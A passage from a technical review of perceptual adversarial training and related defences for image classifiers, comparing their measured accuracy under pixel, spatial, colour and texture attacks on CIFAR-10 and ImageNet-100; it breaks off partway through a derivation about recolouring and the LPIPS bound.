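The table gives accuracy in percent. Union accuracy covers the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked images. Manifold regularization adds a penalty meant to keep the network's outputs stable around each image, and uses no attacks in training.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Union | Unseen mean | LPA |
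|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| All four attacks (maximum) | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 21.4 | – | 1.1 |
| Manifold regularization | 36.8 | 43.4 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 36.2 | 9.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 45.6 | 2.1 |
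| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 9.8 |

Self-bounded PAT reached a union accuracy of 21.9% and AlexNet-bounded PAT 27.8%, compared with 4.6% for the best model trained on L-infinity or L2 perturbations alone. Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy under StAdv. The models trained on pixel noise had less than 10% accuracy under that attack, which limited their union accuracy. PAT removed this limit, but its accuracy under L-infinity attack was about 20 percentage points lower than that of L-infinity training. L-infinity became the limiting attack for the AlexNet-bounded model, which classified 28.7% of images correctly under that attack and 27.8% correctly under all four, so nearly every image that survived the L-infinity attack also survived the other three.

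PAT's lead in unseen mean accuracy is real but smaller than it looks in the table, because the other models' averages include LPA scores and PAT's do not. On L-infinity, StAdv and ReColorAdv alone, the L2-trained model averages 33.6%, self-bounded PAT 49.2% and AlexNet-bounded PAT 53.6%. Excluding LPA matters more for manifold regularization, whose average rises from 36.2% to 42.9%. That is less than three points below self-bounded PAT, although its clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

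### Results on ImageNet-100

Here union accuracy also covers the JPEG attack.

| Training | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Union | Unseen mean | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| StAdv | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| All five attacks (random) | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | – | 0.2 |
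| PAT, self-bounded | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 1.6 |

The comparison between L2 training and AlexNet-bounded PAT is the paper's best evidence that the choice of distance matters in itself. The two models have nearly the same clean accuracy and score within a point of each other under L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. But the PAT model is 16 points more accurate under StAdv and about 10 under ReColorAdv, and its union accuracy is twice as high. The perceptual bound therefore added resistance to spatial and colour changes without measurably reducing accuracy elsewhere.

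The mean accuracies on unseen attacks again need adjusting. Over the four attacks other than L2, the L2-trained model has a mean accuracy of 39.2%, compared with 48.6% for self-bounded PAT and 45.6% for AlexNet-bounded PAT. This reduces PAT's lead from the roughly 15 points that Laidlaw and colleagues report to between six and nine.

### Training on every attack at once

A defender who knows which attacks to expect can train on all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10. The random strategy picks one attack for each training step, and it reached a union accuracy of 0.7%. The average strategy runs every attack and minimizes the mean loss, and it reached 14.7%. The maximum strategy minimizes the loss from the most damaging attack, and it reached 21.4%.

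Self-bounded PAT scored 21.9%, half a point above the maximum strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues report a single figure for each method, without the spread over repeated runs, so that gap could easily be due to chance. AlexNet-bounded PAT leads by more than six points but has much lower clean accuracy. The main result is that PAT did about as well as a defender who knew all four attacks, in about a quarter of the training time.

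The average and maximum strategies took too much compute to run on ImageNet-100, so only the random strategy was tested there. Its union accuracy of 0.9% is far below PAT's, but it was also by far the weakest of the three strategies on CIFAR-10. Although the random-strategy models were trained partly on StAdv, their accuracy against it was only 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on ImageNet-100. How PAT compares with the maximum strategy on larger photographs is unknown.

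### The collapse under LPA

LPA reduced every model in both tables to below 10% accuracy. PAT models did better than those trained on pixel noise, but the self-bounded model had only 2.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the AlexNet-bounded model 9.8%.

The second figure is worse than it looks because that model trained with an AlexNet bound of 1, while the test attack had a bound of only 0.5. Accuracy fell from 71.6% on clean images to 9.8% on LPA images, even though every LPA image was well inside the set the model had trained to resist. L-infinity training, by comparison, kept 49.0% accuracy at its full training bound.

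Part of the reason is probably that the training attack is weaker than the test attack. Fast-LPA runs one round of ten steps, while LPA ran five rounds of 40 in these tests. A network trained only on the images that the shorter search finds can keep weaknesses that a longer search exposes. The set of images within an LPIPS distance of 1 may also be too large for a ResNet-50 to classify all of them correctly. Nobody has separated these explanations by training with full LPA.

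Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using LPA accuracy as a proxy for robustness to many attacks, because the models that did best under LPA also had the best union and unseen mean accuracies. This pattern holds for the top model on each dataset but not for lower-ranked models. On CIFAR-10, three models with union accuracies between 21.2% and 21.9% have LPA accuracies of 1.1%, 2.1% and 9.1%. In a separate experiment, lowering the bound in self-bounded training from 0.5 to 0.4 raised LPA accuracy from 2.1% to 3.2% but cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%.

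### Why a perceptual bound might help

Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that LPIPS puts different attacks on a common scale. They generated L-infinity, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv examples on ImageNet-100 and measured how far each was from its original. The L2 and L-infinity distances varied enormously between attacks, but the LPIPS distances were similar.

If StAdv moves an edge between a black and a white area by half a pixel, the pixels along the edge change by about 0.5, roughly 16 times the usual L-infinity bound of 8/255. An L-infinity bound large enough to include that shift would also let the attacker turn most of the picture into grey noise, and no classifier could learn from such images. Under LPIPS, a small shift and faint noise can be about the same distance from the original, so one moderate bound can include both.

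Laidlaw and colleagues also compared which test images each attack could cause to be misclassified. Nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to LPA, whereas the L2 and StAdv sets overlapped only partly. This is weaker evidence than the distances, because LPA succeeds on almost every image and so would succeed on most images vulnerable to any other attack, even an unrelated one. Knowing which photographs are vulnerable also reveals little about whether their StAdv versions lie within the LPIPS bound.

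### How much depends on the size of the bound

A common scale helps only if the training bound is large enough to reach the test attacks. Dai and colleagues retrained AlexNet-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues had trained versions at 0.7 and 1. Together they give a series:

| Training bound | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
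| 0.7 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 33.2 | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

At a bound of 0.5, PAT's results look much like those of ordinary L2 training. The L2-trained model scored 39.5%, 47.8% and 7.8% under the first three attacks and had a higher union accuracy of 4.0%. On CIFAR-10, replacing the L2 distance with LPIPS achieved little until the bound was increased. Doubling the bound raised StAdv accuracy by nearly 60 points and lowered L-infinity and L2 accuracy by about 10 points each. The first row comes from a different team, so training details may explain small differences between the rows, but they are unlikely to explain differences of this size.

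The same effect appeared by accident in an experiment on the projection step that Fast-LPA omits. When Laidlaw and colleagues added this step to self-bounded training, union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8% and StAdv accuracy from 46.4% to 17.9%, but L-infinity accuracy rose from 30.2% to 35.7%. They suspected that projection had made the bound smaller in practice. To check, they trained without projection, with a bound of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and got similar results, with 4.9% union accuracy and 10.3% under StAdv. So nearly three quarters of the self-bounded model's union accuracy depends on training images outside its stated bound.

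The size of the bound also accounts for PAT's advantage over StAdv training on CIFAR-10. AlexNet-bounded PAT kept 64.5% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on StAdv itself. Laidlaw and colleagues found this surprising and guessed that a wider range of training images helps a model generalize to new photographs, even under a single kind of attack. But when they trained on StAdv with double the usual bound and tested at the usual one, accuracy rose to 76.1%. Doubling the ReColorAdv bound had a similar effect on that attack. On ImageNet-100, PAT didn't outperform StAdv training.

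This weakens the comparison with multi-attack training. If larger training bounds help this much, they might also have raised the maximum strategy above 21.4%, but Laidlaw and colleagues report no such run.

Bound size may even explain why the better version of PAT differs between the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version's bound of 1 was larger relative to the test attacks than the self-bounded version's 0.5, and the AlexNet version had the higher union accuracy. On ImageNet-100, both versions trained with a bound of 0.25, but AlexNet distances there tend to be about twice ResNet-50 distances. The self-bounded version therefore had the larger effective bound, and it had the higher union accuracy. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the AlexNet bound on CIFAR-10 to 0.7 to make the two versions more comparable, the AlexNet version's union accuracy dropped to 16.7%, below the self-bounded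 version's 21.9%.

### Other changes to the training

Attacking every training image, instead of only those the classifier already gets right, raised union accuracy to 26.8%. The gain again came from accuracy against StAdv, which rose from 46.4% to 56.6%, while L-infinity and L2 accuracy barely changed. LPA accuracy rose from 2.1% to 6.5%. This change brought the self-bounded version's union accuracy within one percentage point of the AlexNet version's.

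Further experiments varied the settings of Fast-LPA, which shrinks its step length and raises its penalty $\lambda$ during the attack. Union accuracy fell to 8.1% with a constant penalty and to 17.2% with a constant step length. With both constant, it was 19.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. If a rising penalty were essential, leaving it out should have hurt accuracy in both cases. Either the two settings interact, or union accuracy varies considerably between training runs.

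Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that PAT works best with both features. Of the four versions, that one had the highest union accuracy and the highest accuracy under StAdv, PPGD and LPA. But the version with neither feature had the highest unseen mean, 49.2% compared with 45.6% for the version with both, mainly because it did better under L-infinity and L2 attacks.

### Are the test attacks really unseen?

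Dai and colleagues object that the LPIPS bound already contains a large part of the test attacks, which calls the word "unseen" into question. If a StAdv image lies within the bound, PAT's training attack could in principle have produced it, even though StAdv was never run during training. Such an attack differs in type from the training attack but is no stronger.

The average test attack on CIFAR-10 lay beyond both training bounds, but without projection, some training images were outside the bound as well. The averages also combine four attacks, so they don't show what share of the StAdv images was inside.

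The AlexNet models trained with different bounds give stronger evidence. The test attacks lay at an average distance of 1.13. The model trained with a bound of 0.5 had almost no resistance to StAdv, while the one trained with a bound of 1 classified most StAdv images correctly. Robustness thus appeared as the training bound approached the distance of the test attacks, as one would expect if the objection were right. But being inside the training bound can't fully explain robustness, because the model trained with a bound of 1 misclassified most LPA images made with a bound of 0.5. Being inside the bound seems to help mainly against attacks that, like StAdv, search only a small part of the region within it.

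Laidlaw and colleagues can reasonably reply that the perceptual bound is meant to contain other attacks. In a conference talk, they said their key idea was that most existing kinds of perturbation are subsets of all imperceptible perturbations. A defender who trains within one perceptual bound doesn't need to list the attacks, write code for them or run each one during training, and should also gain some protection from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

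Training on a list of attacks gives much less robustness to attacks outside the list. In Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a model trained on L2 and StAdv together with the maximum strategy classified 75.6% of images correctly under both attacks. When L-infinity and ReColorAdv were added to the test, it classified only 4.8% correctly under all four. Models trained with the average and random strategies did little better, at 7.4% and 5.5%.

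The reply is less convincing about the size of the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues explain their smaller bound for self-bounded PAT by the distances they measured for the test attacks, and they compared training settings by their scores on those same attacks. They describe no separate set of attacks for these choices. A defender who didn't know the attacks would have had little reason to choose an AlexNet bound of 1 over 0.5, yet on CIFAR-10 union accuracy is 27.8% with the first and 2.1% with the second. With PAT, a defender therefore doesn't need to know what kind of attack will come but still has to estimate how large it will be. Human studies could supply that estimate, though the one behind PAT covered only ImageNet-100.

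### Random corruptions

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their models on common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, using 15 types at five levels of severity. They report a relative score. For each type of corruption, it divides the rise in the model's error by the rise in an AlexNet classifier's error:

$$\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_s-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_s-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)},$$

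where $E_s$ is the error rate at severity $s$. Lower is better. Averaged over all types on CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT scored 0.50 and AlexNet-bounded PAT 0.49, compared with 0.54 for L2 training, 0.57 for L-infinity training and 1.59 for ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, the two PAT models scored 0.37 and 0.39, L2 training 0.41 and ordinary training 0.55. L2 training was better than PAT against noise on CIFAR-10, which makes sense because random noise resembles the perturbations it trains on.

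The relative score rewards a model for losing little accuracy, even if its accuracy was lower to begin with. For example, in tests by Kireev and colleagues on ImageNet-100, a published PAT model's accuracy fell from 71.5% on clean images to 45.2% on corrupted ones, a loss of 26 points. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, fell from 86.6% to 47.5%, a loss of 39 points. The PAT model lost less accuracy, but the ordinary model still classified more of the corrupted images correctly.

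PAT also compares less favorably on plain error rates on CIFAR-10. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) calculates, from raw results that Laidlaw and colleagues supplied, that the best PAT model misclassified 23.5% of corrupted images. The same paper reports 17.4% for its own L2-trained ResNet-50 and 23.6% for its L-infinity-trained one, although these two models were trained for much longer and with a different recipe. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of each image, had an error rate of 10.9% without any adversarial training.

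The size of the bound is again a large part of the problem. Kireev and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models trained with an L-infinity bound of 1/255 had 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while a bound of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Larger bounds reduce clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. PAT needs a large bound to resist StAdv, so a single PAT model is unlikely to perform its best against both attacks and corruptions. Methods designed for corruptions, in turn, are weak against attacks. The best model in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* misclassified only 7.8% of corrupted images, but its accuracy was just 1% under an L2 attack with a bound of 1.

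PAT improved calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, Kireev and colleagues measured an average mismatch of 8.0 percentage points for PAT and 10.0 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained PAT with a smaller bound, the figures were 12.0 and 16.6.

### Retraining and later use

Neither outside group repeated the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Kireev and colleagues chose their bound for corruptions, and Dai and colleagues trained plain PAT only at a bound of 0.5 and took the figures for a bound of 1 from the original paper. The 27.8% union accuracy therefore comes from a model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained themselves, though they have published their models for others to test.

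Nobody appears to have published a new retraining of PAT in 2025 or 2026. In 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested defences against the four CIFAR-10 attacks from the PAT paper, but those defences were trained on L2 and StAdv perturbations.

Other recent work uses "unseen" in a narrower sense. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a purification defence, which tries to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it. The researchers fine-tuned the defence on L-infinity perturbations, then tested it on "unseen threats", meaning L2 and L1 attacks (an L1 bound limits the sum of all the pixel changes). Both are forms of pixel noise, so good results against them are weak evidence of robustness to attacks like StAdv, where PAT has most of its advantage.

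## Colour and texture attacks the models never saw

Most of PAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training is against StAdv, which bends the image. Colour attacks don't move shapes, and networks trained on pixel noise resist some of them. The papers that introduced PAT, VR and ALR share one colour attack, ReColorAdv, which recolours a whole image with a single smooth function.

### PAT under ReColorAdv

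Laidlaw and colleagues used a ReColorAdv bound of 0.06 on both of their datasets. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ReColorAdv, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 / 0.4 | 89.1 / 2.4 |
| L-infinity | 86.8 / 54.5 | 81.7 / 37.5 |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 84.9 / 60.6 | – |
| L2 | 85.0 / 53.5 | 75.3 / 31.2 |
| StAdv | 86.2 / 5.1 | 77.1 / 2.9 |
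| ReColorAdv | 93.4 / 65.0 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
| ReColorAdv, double bound | 92.0 / 81.2 | – |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1 / 63.1 | – |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 / 71.0 | 72.6 / 45.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 / 67.5 | 75.7 / 40.8 |

Against ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10, self-bounded PAT reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for a network trained on ReColorAdv itself. As with StAdv, this lead disappears when the ReColorAdv-trained network uses a larger bound in training. PAT leads L-infinity training by 16.5 points, but TRADES, which also trains only on L-infinity noise, closes more than a third of that gap.

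The drop from clean accuracy is a better measure of the harm recolouring does. ReColorAdv lowers the L-infinity model's accuracy by 32 points, self-bounded PAT's by 11 and AlexNet-bounded PAT's by only 4. Nearly all the pictures the AlexNet-bounded model gets wrong under ReColorAdv are therefore ones it would have got wrong without the attack.

PAT resists recolouring less well on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. Self-bounded PAT loses 27 points on ImageNet-100 and finishes 24 points behind the network trained on ReColorAdv, though it still beats L-infinity training by 7.6 points. A likely reason is that PAT's training bound was smaller on ImageNet-100, at 0.25 compared with 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10, while the colour attack kept the same bound.

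The CIFAR-10 models trained with different AlexNet bounds support that explanation. Dai and colleagues measured 60.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv at a bound of 0.5, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured 71.5% at 0.7 and 67.5% at 1. Because clean accuracy fell as the bound grew, the drop in accuracy caused by the attack shrank from 26 points to 8.5 and then 4.

Resistance to colour attacks depends less on the bound than resistance to StAdv does. At a bound of 0.5, the AlexNet-bounded model has almost no resistance to StAdv but still classifies most recoloured images correctly. The projection step removes training images outside the bound. Adding it to self-bounded training sharply lowers accuracy against StAdv but slightly raises accuracy against ReColorAdv, from 71.0% to 73.3%.

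### Conflicting measurements on networks trained on pixel noise

Dai and colleagues' main VR experiments seem to show that ReColorAdv does almost no harm to networks trained on pixel noise. They trained on L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 or L2 perturbations of 0.5, and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under both the source attack and the new one. On CIFAR-10, adding ReColorAdv lowered the L2-trained ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 66.65% to 66.52%. The L-infinity-trained network stayed at 47.47%, so recolouring caused no errors on images it had classified correctly under the source attack.

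The L2 result conflicts with measurements in an appendix of the same paper, which gives accuracy under ReColorAdv alone for several of the regularized networks. Accuracy against two attacks together can't exceed accuracy against one of them alone, so the middle column below should never exceed the last one.

| Network trained with VR | ReColorAdv and source attack | ReColorAdv alone |
|---|---|---|
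| CIFAR-10, L2 | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 75.3 | 45.0 |

Dai and colleagues must have either run a weaker version of ReColorAdv for the first column or made an error compiling it. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

A separate experiment on training compute supports the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues trained unregularized ResNet-18s on L2 attacks of one, three and ten steps. The three networks' accuracies under the L2 attack were within about a percentage point of each other, but under ReColorAdv they were 33.4%, 36.4% and 66.5% respectively. The number of attack steps used in training is unlikely to affect accuracy so much under the colour attack alone. The 66.5% figure also appears in the main results, so it probably comes from the weaker test.

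Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later trained a larger network, a WideResNet, with the same L2 bound. They report about 70% accuracy under the L2 attack, but 33.7% under ReColorAdv in one experiment and 44.9% in another, which is roughly a half and a third lower.

For L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv is indeed the milder attack. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' network, an L-infinity-trained WideResNet was more accurate under ReColorAdv (56.3%) than under the noise (51.0%). ReColorAdv can change a pixel value by more than the noise can, but it must change all pixels of one colour in the same way, which gives the attacker fewer ways to exploit the network's weaknesses.

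This doesn't extend to ImageNet-100, where L-infinity training gave 55.7% accuracy under noise and 37.5% under ReColorAdv. The noise bound there was 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 bound. ReColorAdv was therefore twice as large relative to the noise, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' human study noticed it far more often.

### What variation regularization and ALR add

Dai and colleagues' main results understate the attack's strength, so they show only a small part of the benefit of variation regularization (VR) against it. In those results, an L2-trained ResNet-18 has 66.5% accuracy under the attack without VR and 67.3% with it. The more credible figures are in the mid-30s without VR and 60.1% with it, an improvement of about 25 points.

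Dai and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on all the test attacks, using the most damaging one for each image. It reached 64.0% under ReColorAdv, not far above the 60.1% of the network that never saw a recoloured image in training. On ImageNette, L-infinity training with VR beat this method, by 64.2% to 59.3%. But L2 training with VR reached only 45.0% there, so VR doesn't make up for a badly chosen source attack.

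Combining VR with PAT produced the best result against a colour attack absent from training:

| AlexNet bound | VR weight | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 60.8 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 64.6 | 34.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 80.5 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 67.5 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 72.1 | 69.7 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 70.7 | 29.4 |

At a bound of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, PAT-VR reached 80.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, almost the same as training on ReColorAdv at double the bound. Its clean accuracy is 85.1%, so recolouring lowers its accuracy by less than five points. At a bound of 1, VR could add little because recolouring already did little harm.

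The 80.5% result needs confirmation. Sixteen of the twenty points gained came from raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.1, and Dai and colleagues report one model per setting. Accuracy under L-infinity noise, which they tested with the more reliable AutoAttack, fell over the same range. The higher weight may really improve robustness to colour changes in exchange for robustness to noise, but a stronger colour attack might also find errors that ReColorAdv missed.

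Dai and colleagues show how much the number of attack steps can matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten-step ReColorAdv with a bound of 0.04. It classified 86.6% of images correctly under the ten-step attack but only 39.1% under a 100-step attack, because it had mostly learned to defeat the short search. Training with a VR weight of 1 raised accuracy under the longer attack to 72.9% and reduced clean accuracy by less than a point.

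Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested with only 20 steps of ReColorAdv, so their scores may be somewhat too high. A longer attack is less likely to cause a collapse on that scale in a network that never trained on ReColorAdv, because the network has had no chance to adapt to the short version.

ALR gave gains of the same order as VR. In the main experiment by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, L2 training with an ALR weight of 1 raised accuracy against ReColorAdv from 44.9% to 65.5%. Attacks were then added to the training one at a time, and the network was fine-tuned for ten passes through the data after each addition. Each batch used one of the known attacks, and those currently causing many errors were chosen more often.

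| Attacks in training so far | ReColorAdv, no penalty | ReColorAdv, with ALR |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 44.9 | 65.5 |
| L2, StAdv | 51.1 | 63.3 |
| L2, StAdv, L-infinity | 62.5 | 72.2 |
| L2, StAdv, L-infinity, ReColorAdv | 68.1 | 72.4 |

Adding ReColorAdv to the training improved the network with the ALR penalty by only 0.2 points, compared with 5.5 points for the network without the penalty. The network with ALR was therefore almost as resistant to this colour attack before training on it as afterwards.

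ALR had no such effect on CIFAR-100, where it raised ReColorAdv accuracy from 22.5% to 23.4% after L2 training and lowered it from 33.2% to 31.0% after L-infinity training. Adding ReColorAdv to the training, at the last stage of the sequence that began with L2, raised the ALR network's accuracy against that attack from 25.9% to 34.1%. Clean accuracy on this dataset is only 55% to 68% after the initial training, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues suggest that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve there.

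A penalty that needs less computation than VR or ALR did better than both against colour attacks. It adds random noise to the image and penalizes the resulting change in the class scores, without searching for the worst case. With L2 training, adding this penalty with uniform noise raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 33.7% to 60.2%, compared with 49.0% for VR and 51.0% for ALR in the same experiment. It also lowered accuracy under the L2 attack by 3.4 points. The theory behind VR and ALR concerns the largest change in the scores that the training attack can cause, so it doesn't explain why random noise should help more.

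### Texture-like distortions

The JPEG attack was the closest to a texture attack in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, and PAT did no better against it than L2 training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested VR and ALR against a wider range of attacks, using eight distortions from a newer version of Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-UA.

Four of these attacks add patterns to the image or break up its existing ones. Gabor adds striped noise, and Wood adds rings that look like wood grain. Kaleidoscope lays coloured polygons over the image, while Glitch imitates the displaced bands of a damaged image file. The attacker adjusts each distortion to make the network misclassify the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ReColorAdv for comparison.

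| Training | Gabor | Wood | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 80.3 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| L2, VR | 67.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 32.3 | 49.0 |
| L2, ALR | 65.6 | 73.2 | 79.7 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
| L-infinity | 68.9 | 64.2 | 75.9 | 39.4 | 56.3 |
| L-infinity, VR | 67.2 | 63.4 | 71.7 | 43.2 | 62.1 |
| L-infinity, ALR | 68.8 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 39.9 | 61.0 |

Neither penalty made much difference to accuracy on the four texture-like distortions, where changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 3.7. ReColorAdv accuracy, by contrast, rose by 5 to 17 points. The small gains on the texture-like distortions may be noise. As the ALR weight on the L2-trained network rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, Kaleidoscope accuracy went from 30.1% to 30.2%, 33.4% and 28.8%, while ReColorAdv accuracy rose steadily.

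The penalties did help L2 training against two other distortions in the set. VR raised accuracy from 15.0% to 22.6% under Pixel, which makes parts of the picture blocky, and from 24.6% to 29.1% under Snow, which covers it with flakes. Dai and colleagues found larger gains in earlier VR experiments on an L2-trained ResNet-18, where an image counted as correct only if it also survived the source attack. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.0% under JPEG and from 13.5% to 25.7% under the elastic attack. These earlier experiments used a VR weight of 1, five times the weight in the later experiment.

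Ordinary adversarial training on pixel noise already provides a good deal of resistance to Gabor, Wood and Glitch, but not to Kaleidoscope. No network in the table exceeds 43.2% under Kaleidoscope, whereas one trained on that attack reached 92.0%. The Kaleidoscope-trained network scored only 0.8% under ReColorAdv, a colour attack, and networks trained on Gabor and Wood scored 4.4% and 1.3%. Training on ReColorAdv gave 55.5% under Gabor and 60.9% under Wood, about ten points less than L2 training. Training on either colour or texture changes therefore helps little against the other, and training on pixel noise helps more against both.

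Adding ALR at a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy under ReColorAdv for some specialists, from 0.8% to 63.3% for the Kaleidoscope-trained network and from 4.4% to 56.0% for the Gabor-trained one. VR did slightly better with Gabor, reaching 57.2%, but never exceeded 1.6% with Kaleidoscope. The ALR networks remained below 2% accuracy under L2 and L-infinity noise. It is unusual for a network to withstand strong recolouring but fail on faint noise, so the ReColorAdv results should be tested with a search longer than 20 steps.

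None of the networks in this comparison used PAT, so the comparison doesn't show how a perceptual bound affects these distortions. It also tests patterns that the attacker generates by formula, and texture taken from another photograph may behave differently.

### Freer recolouring and texture transfer

ReColorAdv limits how much each colour can change and requires similar colours to change in similar ways. Bhattad and colleagues' colourization attack, cAdv, has neither restriction. It uses a network to colour a greyscale version of the photograph, guided by a few colour hints. The attacker adjusts these hints using the gradient of the classifier's loss. More hints keep the picture closer to its original colours.

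The texture attack by Bhattad and colleagues, tAdv, starts from a photograph and a second picture that supplies the texture. A separate image network measures texture by how often its channels respond together, regardless of where in the picture. The attacker changes the photograph until these statistics approach those of the second picture and the classifier gives the wrong class. Bhattad and colleagues report that tAdv and their colour attack both worked against JPEG compression, a defence that reduces colour depth and smooths the image, and an adversarially trained model. They published in 2019, before PAT and VR, so that model was trained with neither method.

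*Natural Color Fool* recolours each region of a picture, such as sky, grass or road, using the range of colours found in similar regions across a collection of real photographs. The attacker searches for the combination that most misleads a stand-in classifier, hoping it will also mislead other classifiers. The paper reports average gains over earlier colour attacks of 15 to 33 points against ordinary models and 10 to 25 points against defended ones. Because the attacker needs no gradients from the target model, gradient masking would offer little protection.

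Another group of attacks changes an image's internal description and then converts it back into a picture. Laidlaw and colleagues cite two examples from 2020, both of which predate PAT. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, by Xu and colleagues, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and perturbs the compressed form. The attack targets features that encode style, such as how vivid the colours are or how sharp the outlines look. *Semantic Adversarial Perturbations using Learnt Representations*, by Dunn, Melham and Kroening, perturbs the layers of an image generator.

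The papers that introduced PAT, VR and ALR don't report accuracy under cAdv, tAdv, Natural Color Fool or either feature-space attack. They also don't test attacks built on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. Their ReColorAdv scores are a poor substitute, since a defence can withstand a limited shift of every colour and still fail when grass turns a different but natural shade. The Kaleidoscope results show that a network can resist ReColorAdv fairly well and still fail on most images when the attacker adds large areas of new colour.

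### Several changes at once

An attacker can also recolour an image, bend it and add noise at the same time. In 2019, also before PAT, Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining recolouring with pixel noise produces images that neither attack can make alone. When they added StAdv, they obtained the strongest attack then known against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

Union accuracy doesn't measure resistance to combined attacks, because it covers only attacks applied one at a time. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points in the network's scores, and recolouring, bending and noise would each reduce the lead by 2. The image survives each attack alone, so it counts as robust. If the effects add up, all three together reduce the lead by 6 and the network misclassifies the image.

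LPA comes closest to a combined attack on PAT and VR models, because it may mix colour, position and noise in any way that stays within the LPIPS bound. PAT's low accuracy under LPA, at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10, therefore suggests that its resistance to separate attacks doesn't extend to all mixtures of them. Dai and colleagues used VR with a weight of 0.1 to raise LPA accuracy from 9.8% to 30.8% for the AlexNet bound of 1 and from 2.2% to 29.7% for the bound of 0.5. The VR model with the bound of 0.5 still loses more than half its clean accuracy under LPA, but less than five points under ReColorAdv.

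### Why a natural recolouring can lie outside the bound

LPIPS averages over positions, so a change that covers a large area adds up. Suppose a recolouring affects a share $p$ of the picture and turns the activation vector at each of those positions by an angle $\theta_l$ in layer $l$. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle have a squared distance of $2(1-\cos\theta_l)$, which gives

$$d^2 = \sum_l 2p\,(1-\cos\theta_l).$$

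Take a grey road that fills 40% of a photograph. If one channel in the first layer responds to its rough surface and another to blue, the activations on the road might be (5, 0). After the attacker paints the road blue, they might be (5, 5), a turn of 45 degrees. The first layer alone then contributes a distance of

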